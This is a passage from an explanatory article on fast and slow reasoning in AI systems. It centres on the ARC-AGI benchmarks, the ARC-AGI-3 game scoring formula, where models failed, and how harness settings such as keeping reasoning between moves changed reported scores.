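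Pairing a fast policy with a slower planner is a compromise, since the planner has to run only when one part of the task is finished. Guo and colleagues tried this on five groups of RoboDojo tasks. A vision-language model chose the next step based on the scene and passed it to VPP2 as a short instruction. Average success rose from 27.6% to 57.6%, and success on tic-tac-toe rose from 0% to 38%. Some of the gain may come from training, because the researchers also retrained VPP2 on demonstrations they had split into steps.

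Self-driving cars have even less time to wait for written reasoning. Lu and colleagues point out that if a slow model runs beside a fast controller, the controller has to wait for it or act on reasoning about an earlier moment. They tested their alternative on 441 simulated driving scenes. A model trained only to drive scored 46.4%, one that wrote out its reasoning before each action scored 52.3%, and one that was trained on the same reasoning but didn't write it out while driving scored 52.5%. The last model kept the benefit without the delay, but a single score for all the scenes doesn't show how any of the models handled rare events.

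## Unfamiliar games without instructions

In all the robot tests, the robot received a written instruction stating its goal. A situation is more unfamiliar when the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. The AI researcher François Chollet began the ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) benchmarks in 2019 to try to build tasks that models can't solve from memory. The first two versions consist of puzzles, and the third, from March 2026, consists of games.

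### A new rule in every puzzle

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The solver gets one more starting grid and has to draw the result. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to another puzzle doesn't help.

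People need about 30 seconds to solve one of these puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules in each puzzle, and people need about five minutes to solve one, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, now runs the benchmarks.

In 2020 the best program solved about 20% of the first set by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered immediately did poorly for years, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that such models can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. Written reasoning and test-time training were slower but did better. In test-time training, a system keeps adjusting its weights after it receives the puzzle.

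| System | How it answered | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | At once | 28% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | At once | 92% | – |
| o3, medium effort | After reasoning | 53% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2, very high effort | After reasoning | – | 53% |
| GPT-6 | After reasoning | 98.5% | 95% |
| Best competition entry, 2024 | After training on the puzzle's examples | 53.5% | – |
| Best competition entry, 2025 | After training on the puzzle's examples | – | 24% |

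The two scores for immediate answers come from the time-horizon tests done without written reasoning. ARC Prize measured o3 and lists the GPT-6 scores in its *Results*. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* gives the figure for GPT-5.2. The testers used different sets of puzzles, so small differences between scores mean little.

Training at test time starts from the puzzle's own example pairs. The system usually makes many variants of them, for instance by rotating the grids or exchanging colours, and briefly trains its network on these before answering. The network still produces its final answer by fast pattern completion, but by then the training has made the unfamiliar rule fairly familiar. Training at test time can be cheap. The winner of the 2025 competition, a team from NVIDIA, used a model with only 4 billion parameters and spent about $0.20 per puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025* (2026)),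 compared with $1.90 for GPT-5.2.

The NVIDIA team also trained its model beforehand on artificial puzzles, which points to a weakness of the benchmark. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, millions of times, until almost every test puzzle is similar to one in the training data. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that this has happened with leading models, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as plain numbers, called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC uses the same colour code, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or any colours.

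This shows that Gemini had learned about ARC puzzles, but not how much that helped it. The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra's 92%. Astra may be able to find a new rule without writing anything down, or it may have practised on so many similar rules that few in the test were new to it.

### Games with no stated rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 hand-designed games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on a cell. Models get a short prompt that describes the task as a game they should try to win and explains how to reply, but leaves out the rules and what counts as winning. The grid contains no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and the later ones combine what the player should have learned so far.

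To keep the games distinct, the designers asked whether one program that solved two games could be less than half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its competition.

About ten members of the public tried each game, once each and without training. ARC Prize kept only the games in which at least two people finished every level, so it says that people can solve 100% of them. Individual players did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished one public game, but only two of 14 finished another.

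### One level and its score

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for a completed level:

level score = (human baseline / player's actions)².

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level on their first attempt. A player that needs twice as many actions scores 25% on the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A player that beats the baseline can score slightly over 100%, which can make up for a lower score on another level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer before a move does not lower a model's score.

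Later levels count for more. In a seven-level game, the weights run from 1 to 7 and add up to 28, so the first level makes up 1/28 of the game's score.

One such game is ka59, in which the player has to guide two characters to two targets. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions and never completed the second. Its score of 2.04% for the game implies a score of about 0.57 for the first level (0.0204 × 28), and therefore a human baseline of about 28 actions (√0.57 × 37). Opus needed only about nine more actions than a typical successful person. Even if it had matched the baseline, it would have scored 1/28, or 3.6%, because it completed only the first of seven levels. Of the ten people who tried ka59, three finished it and three didn't complete the first level.

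When ARC Prize released the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model that completed only the first level in one of every seven such games, at a human pace, would average about 0.5%.

The scoring formula can't account for scores this low. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level, so a model that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would score (1/5)², or 4%. The models at launch must therefore have left at least seven out of eight games unfinished. The forum user momom2 objected that squaring the ratio and giving the hardest levels the most weight exaggerates the gap between models and people, and the formula does make weak players look very similar to one another.

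### Where the early models went wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays of two slightly newer models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person then checked the findings.

Most often, a model correctly noticed what an action did but misunderstood how the game worked. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to reproduce a small target picture. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key turned the container and had seen by its sixth that another applied the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan.

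Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 played one game as if it were Breakout and used its moves to test rules the game didn't have. The visual resemblance was a misleading cue, like the short distance to the car wash.

In the third type of failure, the model completed a level without learning why its actions had worked. In ka59, Opus acted on the theory that a click teleported the character it was controlling. The theory was wrong, but the first level could be completed with it anyway. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, but Opus kept clicking on the targets, apparently because the earlier success had reinforced the theory.

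The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a theory early and act on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including some correct ones, but rarely committed to any. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then moved on to theories based on Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize doesn't give counts for the three types, so only the rough order is known. GPT-5.5's reasoning was hidden in the normal test, and the analysis used special runs that encouraged the model to explain its reasoning. More importantly, both models could reason before every move, so their mistakes are failures of slow answering, and some may have been due to how the test was run.

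### Keeping the reasoning between moves

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders looked at why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. They noticed that the standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves, deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and any brief notes in its visible replies, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

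Bigio and Sanders kept the private reasoning and switched on compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much. They estimate that the average human tester would have scored 48%. (These figures aren't directly comparable with scores on the private games, which the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes as harder than the public ones and ARC Prize's later testing policy as easier.)

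OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. But when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it on the private games both ways and confirmed that the harness mattered a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
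| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, because the 99.9% that many news reports give for Astra comes from a different harness than Sol's score. An increase from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months is still very large.

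When Astra kept its reasoning and ran at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

The baseline is fairly demanding because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. In other respects the comparison favours Astra, which could reason at length before each move, while people had about 20 minutes for a whole game. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted.

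Astra recorded positions, rules and plans in a compact shorthand that it made up for each game. One plan, for a game with sliding coloured parts, read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Notes like these let a model carry a theory of the game from one move to the next even in the standard harness, which may partly explain why Astra did so much better there than Sol.

Other companies' models have also improved with better harnesses. The Next Web reports that a harness built by NVIDIA took Claude Opus 5 from scoring 30.2% to completing every level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho at 100% on the public games. Tycho keeps one growing conversation per game and can also write a program that simulates the game, so its score can't be attributed to memory alone. A harness can also help on some games and not others. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1%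 on a variant of one game with a harness from Duke University, but stayed at 0% on another.

### Was Astra answering fast?

The bottom row of the table is the most surprising, but its meaning depends on what the "none" setting turns off. If Astra didn't reason under that setting, it played unfamiliar games almost perfectly while answering at once, which would contradict the idea that fast answering fails on new tasks.

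Vstorm's documentation for its own software says the "none" setting on the earlier GPT-5.2 means no internal reasoning. Outsiders can't easily check whether the same is true of Astra, because the released version doesn't offer that setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to choose "low" instead. ARC Prize's table lists the cost of each run but not the number of reasoning tokens, so it doesn't confirm that the number was zero.

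Even if the setting did turn off private reasoning, Astra could still have reasoned in its visible replies. The standard harness accepts ordinary text as long as it contains an action (ARC Prize), and the prompt tells the model that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. Subramani's questions about rice and physicists prevented this by requiring the answer as the first token.

This explanation fits an odd result in the standard column, where Astra scored twice as high at "none" (35.2%) as at "low" (17.5%). At "low", Astra would have done some of its thinking in private, and the harness would have deleted that part, whereas at "none" any thinking had to go into the reply, which the harness kept. ARC Prize ran each setting only once, so chance may have contributed, but a gap of almost 18 points is large for 55 games.

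In the other column, Astra's score at "none" was 61 points higher than in the standard harness. This is harder to explain, because if Astra had no private reasoning at that setting, there was none to keep. The rest of the harness may have produced the gain by preserving more of the history and summarising it when it grew too long. Writing the summary is a slow step, because the model states what it has learned before making its next move. Another possibility is that Astra reasoned privately despite the setting.

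Even if Astra wrote nothing except its moves, it could still have worked things out over time. Each move is a small experiment whose result stays in the history, and the next move can take it into account. Each choice could then be fast while the game as a whole resembled a search, carried out on the real board instead of an imagined one.

This can't have been blind trial and error, because wasted moves lower the score. To average 96.7%, Astra must have drawn the right conclusions from about as few observations as people need. If it did this without reasoning, its pattern completion is impressive, since the patterns would have to include how to learn a game and not just how to play one.

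The result therefore weakens the claim in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper that models without reasoning can't adapt to tasks they have never seen. But it doesn't show that a single fast answer is enough. On the first move of a new game, no player can know what the keys do, whether from past experience or from reasoning. Players have to learn this by acting and remembering what happened.

A cleaner experiment would be fairly simple to run, because the harness also accepts replies that contain only one action in a fixed format. ARC Prize could require that format, confirm that the model used no reasoning tokens, and keep the full history without summaries. Repeating the test with less and less history would show how much of the score depends on learning across turns.

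The agents closest to fast pattern completion in ARC Prize's 2026 competition still relied on notes. In a round that closed at the end of June, the second and third prizes went to systems in which a small open model looked at the board and returned its next few actions (ARC Prize, 2026). Both systems kept a written memory of their reflections, which the second-placed system updated about every ten steps. The winner used a different small model that wrote and ran Python code as it played.

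### What a closed game leaves out

By November 2026 GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. Smaller models were far behind, even when they were good at the older puzzles:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

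Models that are good at finding a rule from given examples evidently aren't always good at finding one by experiment. However, ARC Prize's list doesn't separate the two harnesses, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 92.5% of ARC-AGI-2, also scored in single figures on the games until OpenAI changed the harness. Some of these models might do much better if they could keep their reasoning.

It is also unclear how new the games still are to the best models. The private games are secret, but since March anyone could see the format and invent thousands of similar games for training, as the *ARC-AGI-3* paper had warned. A model trained this way would still have to learn each game's rules, but training would already have taught it what kinds of rules to expect and how to test for them.

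ARC Prize says that Astra's result isn't proof of general intelligence, partly because the games are closed and deterministic. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one try can show what a key does. If a key worked 70% of the time, a player would need about 50 tries to be reasonably sure that it worked more than half the time. An agent that forms theories from single observations could therefore do very well in these games but badly in a noisy world.

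The games are forgiving in other ways. The board doesn't change until the player acts, so thinking slowly does no harm, whereas taking four seconds per movement was a real disadvantage for the reasoning robot. The player can undo many mistakes and restart a level. Every level has a solution, and the game shows when the player has found it. A doctor with an unusual patient can't restart the case and may never learn whether the diagnosis was right.
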